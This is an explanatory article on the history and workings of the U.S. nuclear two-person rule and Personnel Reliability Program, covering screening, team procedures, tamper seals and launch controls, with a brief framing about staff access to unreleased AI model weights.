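# The two-person rule and personnel reliability programs for nuclear weapons, and their use for staff access to unreleased AI systems

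## What the controls guard against and how they began

The United States military uses the two-person rule and the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) to try to stop any single person from misusing a nuclear weapon. The rule requires at least two authorized people to be present for a sensitive task, each able to spot a wrong act by the other. The program screens the people who work with nuclear weapons or their controls, certifies those who pass, monitors them, and removes those who no longer meet its standards. Both began in the late 1950s and early 1960s. They are part of nuclear surety, the military's term for the combined safety, security and control of nuclear weapons.

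A nuclear weapon has to work, and work quickly, when a valid order arrives, and at no other time. Measures that help meet one of these requirements tend to make the other harder to meet. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) describes how the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, put a growing share of its force on 15-minute alert in the late 1950s. Crews on such alert need live weapons close at hand. The Navy faced the same trade-off. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified records, the Navy long insisted that its shipboard weapons have a removable part, which the local commander kept until someone decided to fire. On submarine missiles, such a part was "intolerable" because it reduced readiness too much.

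A fair number of people have standing access to working nuclear weapons. An insider is a person with authorized access who could misuse it, through malice, coercion or carelessness. Fences and guards do little to stop such a person, and insiders with technical knowledge pose a greater risk. A safety review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that one knowledgeable crew member could tamper with metal shields around the launch circuits and send the missile into powered flight. The Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes.

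Even a trustworthy person can be coerced. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, describes how robbers in December 2004 seized relatives of two officials who held keys to the vault of the Northern Bank in Belfast. The officials let in the robbers, who took £26.5 million. The founders of these controls worried most about a lone madman, but the physician Herbert Abrams, in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1986), judged a serviceman running amok "far less significant" than the ordinary loss of efficiency and reliability that comes with psychological trouble, drink and drugs.

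AI companies hold models they have not released. An employee with the right access could copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) or use the model for private purposes. Many staff need that access for their work, so people ask whether the nuclear controls would suit them too.

### Why each control needs the other

A second person offers little protection if they are drunk, do not understand the task, or are conspiring with the first. The military therefore chooses both people from those in the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). Pedersen quotes a Defense Department handbook that calls for at least two people who are cleared, certified and "task-knowledgeable" whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon.

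Screening has the opposite weakness, which is that it passes some people it should reject. The Air Force knew this before the program existed. In 1957 and 1958 it engaged psychologists, psychiatrists and accident-prevention specialists to study human fallibility and nuclear safeguards. Abrams reports that they concluded good screening might make an unauthorized launch less likely but could not safeguard every act involving a weapon. Schelling (1960) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one hint already in public circulation was that personnel screening in either side's air force might not eliminate every psychotic.

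Later cases supported this. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) describes several from a single submarine base at Bangor, Washington. In July 1989, a fire-control technician on the submarine *Alaska*, one of the crew members who would have carried out an order to fire its 24 missiles, murdered an elderly couple in their home. He was certified under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), and the Navy reportedly reviewed his records and found no problem with the screening. The program also missed the Navy spy John Walker, who was in the PRP as a communications specialist on a Polaris submarine and from 1968 led a ring that sold classified documents to the Soviet Union.

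The two controls strengthen each other, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one person in a hundred in an unscreened force would misuse a weapon if given the chance. About one in 10,000 randomly drawn pairs would then consist of two such people. If screening cuts the share of such people to one in a thousand, the figure for pairs drops to one in a million, so a tenfold reduction in risky individuals produces a hundredfold reduction in risky pairs. This calculation assumes that one partner's failing is unrelated to the other's. The Belfast robbers, who coerced both keyholders at once, show how easily that assumption can be false.

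### An older method from banks and railways

Two-person control is at least a century older than the twin keys for launching missiles, though many people think it was invented during the Cold War. Pedersen quotes a security researcher who dates it to those keys.

In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway carried gold worth £12,000 from London toward Paris in safes that each had two locks with different keys. The company kept the keys off the train, in London and in the port of Folkestone, so that nobody could open a safe on the way. Edward Ager, a career criminal, defeated this arrangement with the help of two insiders. One of them supplied a wax impression of the London key, and Ager himself made an impression of the Folkestone key, which a railway employee kept in an unlocked cupboard. Pedersen attributes the loss to the company's administration, since the locks did not fail.

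Banks began using the method because they feared lawsuits. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained that attendants at safe-deposit vaults often handled both keys to a box, the company's and the customer's, sometimes with the customer out of sight. If something then went missing, the company would have trouble showing that its staff had not taken it. The committee wanted the practice stopped, mainly to limit the companies' liability.

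### From Iklé's memorandum to the two-man rule

In the first years after 1945 the United States had few atomic bombs, and civilians kept custody of them. Custody shifted to the military with what Wainstein and colleagues call "surprising speed" as the Soviet threat grew and commanders wanted weapons near their forces. By the late 1950s the military had nuclear weapons stationed around the world. The newer ones had a "sealed-pit" design, with the fissile material permanently inside its shell of high explosive, so anyone who reached one had access to a complete weapon.

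Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, then an Air Force think tank, addressed the danger in research memorandum RM-2251, dated 15 October 1958. In an archive entry named after the memorandum, *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”*, Wellerstein (2018) calls it a key document in the history of nuclear safety. He highlights its proposals to put locks on the weapons themselves and to make more use of environmental sensors, which keep a weapon from firing until they detect the conditions of authorized use. In a missile, for instance, such a sensor closes the arming circuit only during an actual launch.

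Iklé went further in his own account, written decades later and reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion* (2005). Before 1957, he recalled, American weapons had no safety locks, and sometimes a single airman might have had access to a weapon: "One man alone could have triggered an unauthorized nuclear detonation." He remembered recommending coded locks and that two people always be in charge of critical controls. RAND sent him to brief the Pentagon, where General Curtis LeMay heard of the study and ordered the Air Force to carry out every recommendation.

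Wellerstein's summary doesn't mention a second person, so the claim that Iklé's study proposed the two-person rule relies on Iklé's own recollection of his success. The claim may well be right, since the public copy of the memorandum has deletions and a short archive entry might not mention everything.

Firmer evidence for the rule comes from October 1961, when the Sandia Corporation, which managed the weapons laboratory of that name, produced a report on the safety and control of the new sealed-pit weapons. Delfred Olson, its chief manager for nuclear safety, drafted the report, and his colleague William Stevens finished it. They recommended coded controls and a "two-man rule", which meant "no single individual allowed access to a weapon". Sandia's previous big safety report, in 1959, had concentrated on accidents. By 1961 allied troops were about to train on American weapons in their own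 countries, and the safety staff had also begun to worry about deliberate acts. Stevens thought the military's manuals and training were so thorough that they could teach a bad actor how to defeat the weapons, and he wanted the manuals to be less detailed and to go to fewer people.

The Air Force objected when Sandia's engineers presented their sensors as "goofproofers" against handlers' mistakes, replying that it had no "goof off" personnel. But it did accept a control that required a second crew member. The Strategic Air Command's bombers already had a switch that armed the bombs, but safety experts thought it was too easy to use. They added another switch, mounted separately, so that a second crew member had to confirm the intent to release a bomb.

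It is unclear exactly when the rule began. Reiter, in the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, places it in the late 1950s, but Sandia was still recommending it in October 1961. The earliest nuclear evidence Pedersen found is National Security Action Memorandum 160, which President Kennedy issued on 6 June 1962. That order concerned coded locks (permissive action links) for weapons in NATO hands. In an attached paper, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, put "an individual psychotic" first among the dangers. The dates probably differ because the rule was introduced piecemeal. LeMay could impose it on the Air Force soon after Iklé's briefing, but he had no authority over the other services or the allies.

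### The start of the Personnel Reliability Program

Screening became a requirement for all the services in late 1962. Realtime1960s, a website that retells the news of that decade, carries a report from 28 November 1962 of a new Defense Department regulation. The regulation required strict screening of anyone who might control or handle nuclear weapons, to prevent an emotionally unstable person from setting one off.

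On the same day, officials confirmed an incident they had kept quiet for four years. In 1958 a sergeant had threatened to fire a pistol at a nuclear bomb to kill himself. He was a special weapons maintenance technician, whose job was to look after such bombs. His supervisors talked him out of it. A Pentagon official said that a shot could at most have set off the TNT in the bomb, without a nuclear detonation. Even if that is correct, preventing an explosion depended on whether the sergeant's supervisors could persuade him not to shoot.

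The program soon guarded against far more than madness. By 1981 the Defense Department's directive listed loss, theft, sabotage and accidental damage as well as unauthorized use. The current policy, reprinted in the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), is to certify "only those persons who demonstrate reliability" and to evaluate them continuously. The need to keep the weapons usable still limits the program. Abrams noted in 1991 that the department had begun to describe the PRP as a peacetime program, whose procedures might be impractical in war. Unscreened people could then end up in control of nuclear weapons when a mistake would matter most.

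Not every nuclear power copied the American approach. France ran security investigations on its nuclear personnel, gave them a written psychological test, and re-examined them twice a year. When Abrams compared France and Britain, Britain used only its normal checks of fitness for service.

### How many people the program covers

The PRP was once the size of a small city, and it has shrunk a great deal.

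| Year | People in the PRP | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | All services | Abrams |
| 1980 | 114,028 | All services | Abrams |
| 1985 | 101,598 | All services | Abrams |
| 1990 | 66,510 | All services | Abrams |
| 2012 | More than 12,000 | Air Force only | Air Force release |

The total fell by 44 percent between 1975 and 1990, and more than half of that drop came after 1987. Abrams writes that the total probably fell because the military had fewer weapons, kept them at fewer sites, and had replaced some of the guards with automated surveillance. The U.S. Army has since given up custody of nuclear weapons, according to a revision of its *Nuclear Surety* regulation.

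The last figure in the table comes from an official release, *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014). It covers only the Air Force, so it should not be compared with the totals above it. The Air Force's own count at the end of 1984 was 53,255, about half the program at the time, so its count had fallen by roughly three-quarters in 28 years. Totals from more recent years may leave out guards whom earlier ones included, because the Defense Department's 2015 manual lets each service write separate reliability rules for the people who guard nuclear weapons and use those in place of the PRP.

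The Bangor base had about 5,000 servicemen around 1990. Of these, 1,024 held PRP certification, and they looked after some 1,700 nuclear weapons. Airmen complained about the program's paperwork, but in 2012 commanders, unit monitors and medical and personnel offices at Air Force bases spent nearly 38,000 hours running it, or only about three hours for each person certified.

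## How a two-person team works, step by step

The U.S. Air Force calls its version of the two-person rule the two-person concept. The procedure used to have its own short instruction, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013). The much longer *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) replaced it and, as amended in April 2022, contains the current wording. Much of the old text carried over almost word for word, but a few differences matter to anyone who wants to copy the procedure.

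A unit marks the area where the rule applies, limits who can enter, and forms a team. The team members watch each other throughout the task and until they have secured the weapon or an authorized team has relieved them. They immediately report anything that goes wrong.

### Marking the zone and limiting entry

A no-lone zone is an area where no one may be alone because it contains a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. A critical component is a part, such as a missile guidance set, that could contribute to an unauthorized arming, launch or retargeting if someone bypassed, activated or tampered with it. For some of these parts, the two-person rule applies from the factory until they are destroyed.

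Units mark the zone at its internal entry points. They may not post signs outside that show which buildings or aircraft fall under the rule, or paint identifying stripes on equipment that holds critical components. This is probably because attackers could also use such markings to find their targets.

Everyone gets a briefing before going in. Workers learn what the operation is, where the weapons and critical components are, how the two-person rule applies, and what to do in an emergency. Visitors get a briefing tailored to the area they will see.

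The guards who control entry are also subject to the two-person rule, but they are not allowed to form a team with anyone inside the zone. The Air Force gives no reason for this, but a likely one is that a guard at the door is busy with the people arriving and can't follow what a technician is doing to a weapon. If the guard counted as the second person, a technician could work alone for an hour while the paperwork showed a team of two.

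Some people who don't qualify for a team still need to work inside, such as an electrician repairing the lights. The U.S. Air Force lets such a person in only for a specific task and only with a two-person team as escort, so the group has at least three people. One certified escort would not be enough, because the electrician could not recognize a wrong act by the escort, who would in effect be alone with the weapon.

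### Who can be on a team

A team has at least two members. The commander must authorize each of them, and a supervisor must verify that they meet five conditions:

1. They hold certification under the personnel reliability program.
2. They know the nuclear surety requirements of the task.
3. They can "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure".
4. They have completed nuclear surety training.
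5. Their unit has designated them to perform the task.

On the first condition, the current text refers to a Personnel Reliability *Assurance* Program, a broader term that covers both the PRP and the Air Force's separate rules for arming its guards. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team. Foreign nationals can serve on teams with Americans at allied bases if their own country screens them in an equivalent way.

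The third condition matters more than mere presence. Suppose a technician connects a cable to the wrong point on a warhead. A partner who has never learned the procedure won't recognize the error. That partner might deter a saboteur who overestimates their knowledge, but won't stop one who knows they are untrained, and won't catch an honest mistake either.

Team members must also detect a wrong act promptly, because they must "take immediate, positive steps" to prevent or stop it. A partner who works out what happened the next day can help an investigation, but the weapon will have been in an unknown state overnight. The Air Force also ties the ability to detect wrong acts to the particular task. An expert on bombs may not recognize a wrong act during work on a missile.

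Written procedures make this demand realistic. The Air Force labels certain steps in its technical manuals as nuclear surety procedures, and technicians must perform those steps exactly as written. The partner can then compare each act with the text and doesn't have to judge whether an improvised step is clever or malicious. A second person would find it far harder to detect problems promptly in work that has no written procedure.

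The two-person rule requires knowledgeable partners, and anyone who can recognize sabotage also knows something about how to commit it. A technician needs to know the correct procedure well, but not the best ways around the safeguards. The Air Force deals with part of this problem by barring from the teams anyone with access to Sigma 14 information, the Energy Department's category for ways in which someone might deliberately detonate a weapon without authority, and anyone whose personnel records carry a code linked to the service's studies of unauthorized launch. William Stevens at Sandia had a similar worry in 1961, when he wanted less detailed manuals.

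### Violations and permitted lapses

A violation occurs when someone left alone in the zone has had an opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. The U.S. Air Force defines opportunity as the time and physical proximity needed to do so. Nobody has to show that the person touched anything or meant harm. This test is much easier to apply than one based on intent, because witnesses can usually establish where people stood and for how long.

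Under the same definition, a momentary breach is not a violation if nobody could have exploited it. The definition also allows one team member to go briefly out of sight to perform a specific task when constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible. In a team of more than two, one member may enter a lavatory or other closed compartment inside the zone if the compartment gives no access to the weapon and the others know where the person is and why.

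Larger departures from the rule need specific authority. An emergency can justify one if it immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, but an exercise of the war plans doesn't count. The safety rules for a particular weapon system can also authorize a departure.

Two officers staff each launch control center for Minuteman III, the Air Force's land-based nuclear missile. The center is an underground room from which the crew monitors and can launch missiles. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) allows one of the two to sleep on duty under ordinary conditions. Both must be awake if, for example, a container of authenticators (the materials used to check that an order is genuine) is unlocked, codes may have been compromised, a seal is in doubt, a blast door is unsecured, or a visitor is in the room, with a narrow exception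 for certain senior commanders. Otherwise, the Air Force accepts a locked door, intact seals and oversight by other launch centers in place of a second officer who is awake.

The 2020 instruction added an exception for launch control centers from which maintenance teams have removed all critical components. One qualified person may watch the door alone if two combination locks secure the entrance and no one knows both combinations. The person at the door may know one combination while the maintenance team knows the other. In that case, the team also puts a numbered seal on the door and confirms the number with a unit elsewhere, and nobody may keep spare seals at the site. Alternatively, the maintenance team may split the two combinations among its members, with the person at the door knowing neither.

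The main differences between the two instructions are these:

| Subject | 2013 instruction | Current instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make sure a lone person cannot perform an incorrect act | Minimize and detect opportunities for a lone person to do so |
| Signs | No rule on where to post them | At internal entry points, never outside |
| Team members | Must meet the five conditions | Must meet the same five, with the commander's authorization and a supervisor's check |
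| Escorts | "Should" be able to detect wrong acts | "Must" be able to detect them |
| Departures from the rule | Weapon safety rules and emergencies | The same, plus the emptied launch control center; units must report emergencies |
| Response to a broken seal | Major commands prescribe it | The maintenance squadron commander prescribes it |

The change of aim is probably the most significant. A procedure that tolerates brief losses of sight can't "make sure" of anything, so the newer wording more accurately describes what the old procedure already did. It also explicitly includes detection after the fact as well as prevention. However, the new glossary still states the aim in absolute terms, saying that a lone individual never has the opportunity to tamper undetected.

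### Reporting

Team members report deviations to their supervisor immediately. Anyone who detects a violation has a duty to report it, including the person who was left alone.

The Air Force grades nuclear mishaps by code word. The most serious is NUCFLASH, for events that could create a risk of war, and the least serious is DULL SWORD, for deficiencies that fall short of an accident or incident. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Weapons Safety Investigations and Reports* (2024), a violation of the two-person rule that gave someone the opportunity to tamper is a DULL SWORD. Units don't have to report a momentary loss of two-person control if no one could have used it to tamper with a critical component or remove codes undetected.

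This exemption seems to excuse slightly more than the definition of a violation does. An incident is a violation if a lone person could have tampered at all, but it is exempt from reporting if they could not have done so unnoticed. On that reading, a person left alone for a moment beside a sealed panel might have committed a violation that needn't be reported, because breaking the seal would have left a trace.

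Self-reporting works badly if people expect punishment for it. The Air Force conducts safety investigations solely to prevent mishaps, and anyone who wants evidence for disciplinary action must gather it separately. It also forbids commands from publishing statistics that compare units by their reports, partly because such comparisons could make reporting less accurate. These protections have limits, since under the 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction, military personnel who ignored its mandatory provisions would violate Article 92 of the military's criminal code, which covers failure to obey orders and regulations.

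The ban on comparisons also limits analysis. The reporting criteria are so broad that a high count could mean careless teams or conscientious reporters. An outsider could not tell which of two bases was safer from their numbers of DULL SWORD reports.

In its additions to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2023), the service's European command describes what happens after a violation of the two-person rule. The report goes through the command post to the wing commander, who must have it investigated promptly. A two-person team then determines whether anyone performed an unauthorized act, inspects the critical components involved, and verifies their status. The equipment is treated as suspect until two qualified people have checked it, regardless of what the person who was alone with it says.

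### Tamper seals

People can't watch every switch all the time, so the Air Force also uses seals that show whether someone has moved or opened something. Seals don't prevent tampering, and they reveal it only if someone inspects them and nobody can replace them unnoticed.

The Air Force authorizes two kinds of wire seal. One is a piece of soft material that the installer crimps with a controlled die, leaving a distinctive mark. The other locks itself, can't be reopened, and carries a serial number or other unique identifier. The wire runs through a switch, cover, handle or lever, so moving the part breaks the wire or the seal. Teams may use these seals only inside no-lone zones. A separate device, the tamper detection indicator, shows whether someone has activated a critical component or reached its interior. The National Security Agency develops these indicators, and reading some of them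 requires special equipment.

Only a two-person team may install a seal or verify that it is intact. The people who install seals must not be the ones who store and account for them. Otherwise a custodian with access to a weapon could break its seal, tamper with the weapon, install a new seal and change the inventory to match. With the jobs separated, an installer can't get an extra seal without the custodian noticing, and the custodian has no authority to install one.

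The European additions set detailed rules for handling and recording seals. Custodians may not install or remove seals. They count the seals and dies each day someone opens the store, and at least once a month otherwise. When a crew seals an aircraft, it records the serial number or the crew's mark, the date and time, and the crew chief's signature. Staff destroy the markings on used seals to prevent reuse, and training seals must look different from real ones.

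If a two-person team sees a seal break during authorized work, the team replaces it and no mishap report is necessary. If someone finds a seal already broken and nobody knows why, the unit keeps control of the system, investigates with the weapons safety manager, checks the system's integrity, and reseals it only after the system passes that check. In Europe, a two-person team guards the item until the unit has replaced the seal. For a loaded aircraft, the checks include a new security search of the aircraft and a visual inspection of its weapons and release equipment.

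Missile crews inspect the seals in their launch control center at every crew change, or every 24 hours if the crew hasn't changed, so a tampered seal might go unnoticed for up to a day. If a code that can't be overwritten has passed through a device, the Air Force doesn't accept a seal alone as a substitute for two-person control, presumably because a broken seal would reveal the theft of the code without undoing it.

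### A worked example

In this invented example, three technicians have to replace an aging part in a warhead inside a storage structure. All three meet the five conditions. Their chief briefs them on the job, the boundaries of the no-lone zone, and the emergency procedures. Two padlocks secure the entrance, and no one person can open both, so two of the technicians each open one. They go in together and begin work.

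Half an hour later the chief uses a lavatory that opens off the bay. The other two can't see him, but they know where he is and why, and the lavatory gives no access to the warhead. They are also still watching each other. This lapse is permitted, but it would not be in a team of two, because the chief's absence would leave one technician alone with an open weapon. A third person is expensive but lets a long job continue through ordinary interruptions.

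Later, the team finds that the replacement part has the wrong number on its label. The chief goes out to the truck to check the paperwork, and one technician follows with the part. Each assumes that someone else has stayed with the remaining technician, who spends four minutes alone within arm's reach of the open warhead but touches nothing.

This is a violation, and the team must report it. The definition requires only the time and proximity to tamper, and the technician had both during four minutes at that distance. A guard stood at the entrance throughout, but an entry controller can't form a two-person team with someone inside. The team tells its supervisor, the unit files a DULL SWORD report, and qualified people inspect the warhead before work resumes.

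If the chief had noticed in the doorway and turned back after two seconds, while the technician stood across the room, nobody would have had an opportunity to tamper and no violation would have occurred. For absences between two seconds and four minutes, someone has to judge how long tampering would take, and the first people to do so are often the ones who made the mistake.

### How equipment enforces the rule

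Everything described so far depends on people following instructions. Missiles and aircraft also have equipment designed to require a second person.

The best-known example is the pair of launch keys in the classic Minuteman control center, whose switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both at once. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) sets the general requirement that no single operator be able to transmit the authorization or launch command for a ground-launched missile. A September 2023 memorandum, valid for at most a year, changed "or" to "and". Read literally, the new wording might allow one operator to send either command as long as nobody could send both, though the Air Force may not have intended this.

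Aircraft with more than one crew member need separate consent controls, far enough apart that different people must operate them. Safety experts added a second switch to the Strategic Air Command's bombers on the same principle. The criteria make an exception for aircraft built for several crew members but intended for one person in combat. Ground staff can then bypass the second control before takeoff, but nobody can bypass it in flight. Single-seat aircraft can also carry nuclear weapons, so the two-person rule doesn't apply to every weapon all the way to its target.

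Two officers in one room might go wrong together, so the missile force spreads control over several launch control centers. At least two centers must normally be able to monitor each missile in a squadron and inhibit its launch. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized launch command must immediately begin the procedure to block it. A launch command from a single center counts as one "vote" and starts a timer, which the U.S. Air Force sets to at least 30 minutes so that other crews have time to notice and intervene.

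The timer is a compromise between preventing misuse and keeping the missiles usable. If a lone vote had no effect, an enemy could disable a squadron by destroying all but one of its control centers. The delay presumably lets a surviving crew carry out a valid order but gives the other centers half an hour to stop a rogue crew.

If only one center can still monitor and inhibit the missiles, the Air Force uses other safeguards to replace the missing one. Both officers must stay awake, and the launch panel in the room normally holds only the code for blocking a launch. The panels with working launch codes stay under two-person control or in a secured area at the main base. If a crisis requires those panels in the control center, a second crew joins the first, bringing the total to four officers, and both crews must authenticate an order before anyone starts a launch command.

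Codes add another safeguard. A permissive action link is a coded lock, in or attached to a nuclear weapon system, that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. These locks must allow only a limited number of wrong attempts and have a way to detect tampering. Comparable coded systems have protected weapons on American bombers and land-based missiles. For ground-launched missiles, the U.S. Air Force also requires that the weapon system not contain enough information to launch until it receives an emergency action message, the encrypted message that authorizes action with nuclear weapons.

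Unlike a pair of keys, a code held elsewhere leaves the people beside the weapon without something they need. Two conspirators can turn two keys, and ten could overpower a guard, but they would still lack the code. The Air Force applies the same principle to the people who handle codes. No individual, courier team or installation team may have any combination of codes and devices that would reveal what is needed to enable or launch a weapon. The Air Force calls one form of this "split-handling" and designs it to keep the entire launch function from a two-person team as well as from an individual. The limit on teams matters because crews have broken the two-person rule together.

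### The president's order

The two-person rule applies only below the level of the president, who alone has the authority to order the use of American nuclear weapons. Advisers may take part in the decision, but the law does not require any of them to agree.

Both officers in a launch control center must confirm that an order is genuine before acting on it. They don't review the decision to give it, so a second officer adds no protection against a genuine order that is reckless or mistaken. The Air Force's definition of an unauthorized launch covers only a deliberate launch before the execution of an emergency war order. Its safety designers similarly treat targeting data that arrives through national command channels as valid on receipt.

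## Choosing the positions and screening the people

Before a unit screens anyone for the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), it has to decide which of its jobs require a certified person. The Department of Defense's manual for all the services, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), sets the rules for both steps.

### Sorting the jobs

A job's category depends mainly on access and technical knowledge. Access means the opportunity to tamper with or modify a nuclear weapon, a critical component, or the codes and devices that control a weapon's use. Technical knowledge means knowledge that would let someone deliberately interfere with a weapon in a way that "could go undetected during normal monitoring or operations" and could arm, release, detonate, disable or degrade it.

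A job that combines access with technical knowledge is a critical position, and a job with access but no technical knowledge is a controlled position. Anyone who can directly or indirectly cause a launch, or who controls launch codes or targeting materials, also holds a critical position, however little they know about the hardware. Armed guards and entry controllers hold controlled positions even if they never touch a weapon.

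| Job | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile crew member or bomber pilot | Critical | Can launch or release a weapon |
| Technician who replaces aging weapon parts | Critical | Access and technical knowledge |
| Distributor of sealed authenticators or material for coded locks | Critical | Controls what others need to use a weapon |
| Crane operator who moves weapons | Controlled | Access without technical knowledge |
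| Custodian of keys and codes that give access to weapons | Controlled | Controls the way in |
| Guard inside the restricted area | Controlled | Protects the weapons |
| Backup guard outside the restricted area | None | No direct role in guarding the weapons |
| Cook or clerk in a missile or bomber unit | None | No access |

Two people who both look after codes can therefore fall into different categories. The custodian of the codes to a storage area holds only a controlled position, presumably because someone who stole those codes still couldn't set off the weapons inside. The category also depends more on the assigned duty than on the person's skill. A bomb-disposal technician whose mission is to make a damaged weapon safe holds a critical position, while one who only supports the first emergency response needs no certification.

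The Department of Defense doesn't count people as having access while certified staff escort or observe them, provided the staff could detect a wrong act. An electrician who repairs lights in a no-lone zone under escort can therefore stay outside the program. This leaves far fewer people to screen, but it relies on the escort paying attention, because nobody has screened the electrician for reliability.

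Units must keep PRP positions to the minimum that the mission requires. One reason is that a smaller program will probably contain fewer dangerous people whom screening missed. If there is one such person in every thousand people admitted, a program of 10,000 will contain about ten, and a program of 5,000 about five. A smaller program also leaves each certifying official, the commander or designated officer who judges reliability, with fewer people to observe.

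Certifying officials must review the list of positions every year and add or cancel positions as needed. Otherwise, a squadron that had handed a task to another unit might keep the old position on its list, and whoever filled it might keep access they no longer needed. But if a unit cuts too many positions, one illness could leave it without enough certified people to form a two-person team. The department wants certified people to fill vacancies "as rapidly as possible".

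### One candidate's path to certification

Suppose the Air Force picks a sergeant for a critical position, replacing aging parts in warheads. She needs eligibility for a Top Secret clearance, normally based on an investigation that closed within the past five years. Secret eligibility is enough for a controlled position. For both kinds of position, the department requires a reinvestigation every five years, and a new investigation for anyone who has been out of military or government service for more than two years. Government security adjudicators decide whether she is eligible. The certifying official checks that they have done so, reads the results where appropriate, and can ask for a new investigation if serious allegations come to light.

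Medical staff then review her health records, including dental and mental health records. A specially trained clinician, called the competent medical authority, alone decides which medical facts bear on her reliability and passes them to the certifying official, who decides whether she is suitable. If the records are inadequate, the clinician evaluates her directly and arranges a mental health consultation if she seems to need one. The department can disclose service members' health information for this purpose without their authorization, but it needs authorization from civilian employees and contractors. The Department of the Air Force's edition of the manual lets clinicians describe a condition in general terms to protect privacy, as long as the certifying official learns of every factor that could count against the person.

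The certifying official also reads her personnel file in detail, along with other official records and whatever people at the base know about her conduct. The official must then interview her personally, and may not do so as part of a routine briefing for newcomers. The interview covers the program's standards and introduces her to the monitoring that will follow: her duty to report problems that could affect her reliability, and her colleagues' part in watching for them.

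She must take a drug test. At this point the manual requires her to show only the potential to become technically proficient, but the policy behind it, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016), requires people to be fully qualified for their position. The two requirements are compatible if she finishes her training after certification but before she works as a full member of a team.

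She won't have to take a polygraph test. The department gives random polygraphs only to people in designated nuclear command and control posts, such as those who prepare authentication codes, and the tests cover only counterintelligence questions.

The certifying official alone decides whether to certify her. That official must also be in the PRP, in a category at least as high as that of any nuclear job in the unit, and must have enough personal contact with subordinates to judge them continually. The reviewing official, a more senior officer who manages the program, screens and certifies the certifying official but doesn't have to approve each new member. Revoking a certification, however, takes both officials. The separate clearance and medical reviews limit the harm a lenient certifying official can do, but that official can still accept a candidate whose health record worried the clinician.

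### What counts for and against a candidate

The department's 2016 policy defines reliability as a combination of integrity, trustworthiness, emotional stability, professional competence, and unquestioned loyalty to the United States. Candidates must be U.S. citizens and must also meet these qualifying criteria:

- They are dependable, mentally alert and technically proficient enough for the job.
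- They adjust to changes at work and can function in adverse conditions or an emergency.
- They have good social adjustment, emotional stability, integrity, sound judgment and allegiance to the United States.
- They have a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty.

These criteria are too broad to settle a difficult case, and two officers could disagree about who has "good social adjustment". The Department of Defense therefore gives certifying officials nine suitability factors, with examples of what should concern them and what might ease the concern.

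| Factor | Examples of concerns | Examples of mitigating conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Personal conduct | Dishonesty, rule-breaking, secrets that invite blackmail | Corrected a false statement before anyone confronted them |
| Emotional, mental and personality disorders | Condition that may impair judgment, failure to take prescribed medication | Recent professional opinion that the condition is under control |
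| Finances | Unpaid debts, unexplained wealth | Job loss or medical emergency caused the debts |
| Criminal conduct | One serious crime or several lesser ones, credible allegations even without a charge | Acquittal, clear evidence of rehabilitation |
| Drugs | Any misuse | An isolated incident, successful treatment |
| Alcohol | Drunk driving, drinking on the job, binge drinking | No pattern of incidents, treatment followed by a year's abstinence |
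| Sexual harassment and assault | Unwelcome advances, a hostile workplace | Not recent, with no similar conduct since |
| Security violations | Deliberate, repeated or negligent violations | Inadvertent, or due to poor training |
| Misuse of computer systems | Unauthorized entry, forbidden removal of software or storage media | Unintentional, or followed by a prompt effort to put it right |

Several factors concern pressure from other people. Someone deep in debt might sell access, and someone with a damaging secret might give access to a blackmailer. Steps that remove the pressure therefore count as mitigating conditions. Disclosing the secret, for example, leaves a blackmailer with much less leverage.

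Six conditions disqualify a candidate, or decertify someone already in the program, whatever the mitigating circumstances:

1. Alcohol use disorder, if the person then fails the prescribed treatment or doesn't take part in it.
2. Unauthorized involvement in trafficking, growing, making or selling illegal or controlled drugs, including cannabis.
3. Any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks.
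4. Severe substance use disorder.
5. Revocation of the person's security clearance.
6. The certifying official's loss of confidence in the person's reliability.

Four of the six concern alcohol or drugs. A conviction for a violent crime is not on the list, though it might well keep a candidate from holding the clearance. The rule on flashbacks is the harshest, because it has no time limit. One dose of LSD at 17 would exclude a 40-year-old, whereas cannabis use before joining the military doesn't necessarily do so. A lifetime ban also encourages candidates to hide drug use that often only they know about, because they are certain to be rejected if they admit it and only risk rejection for dishonesty if they lie.

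The sixth condition, loss of confidence, is more a matter of judgment than a fixed rule, and the department also lists it among the personal conduct concerns that officials should weigh. Because the department makes it mandatory as well, no one has to certify a person they don't trust, even if they can't point to a specific offense.

### Judgment instead of a score

Outside the mandatory list, certification depends on "an overall common sense judgment by the certifying official". The department tells officials to consider the whole person and judge each case on its merits, rather than give each factor points and apply a pass mark.

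A points system would be hard to calibrate because deliberate misuse of a nuclear weapon is so rare that nobody could check whether a pass mark of 70 worked better than one of 60. The rarity would also make most rejections false alarms. Suppose one candidate in a thousand would misuse a weapon, and a scoring system caught 90 percent of such people while wrongly flagging 5 percent of everyone else. It would reject about 55 harmless people for every dangerous one. Human judges face the same odds, but they can at least ask whether a candidate's debts came from gambling or a hospital bill.

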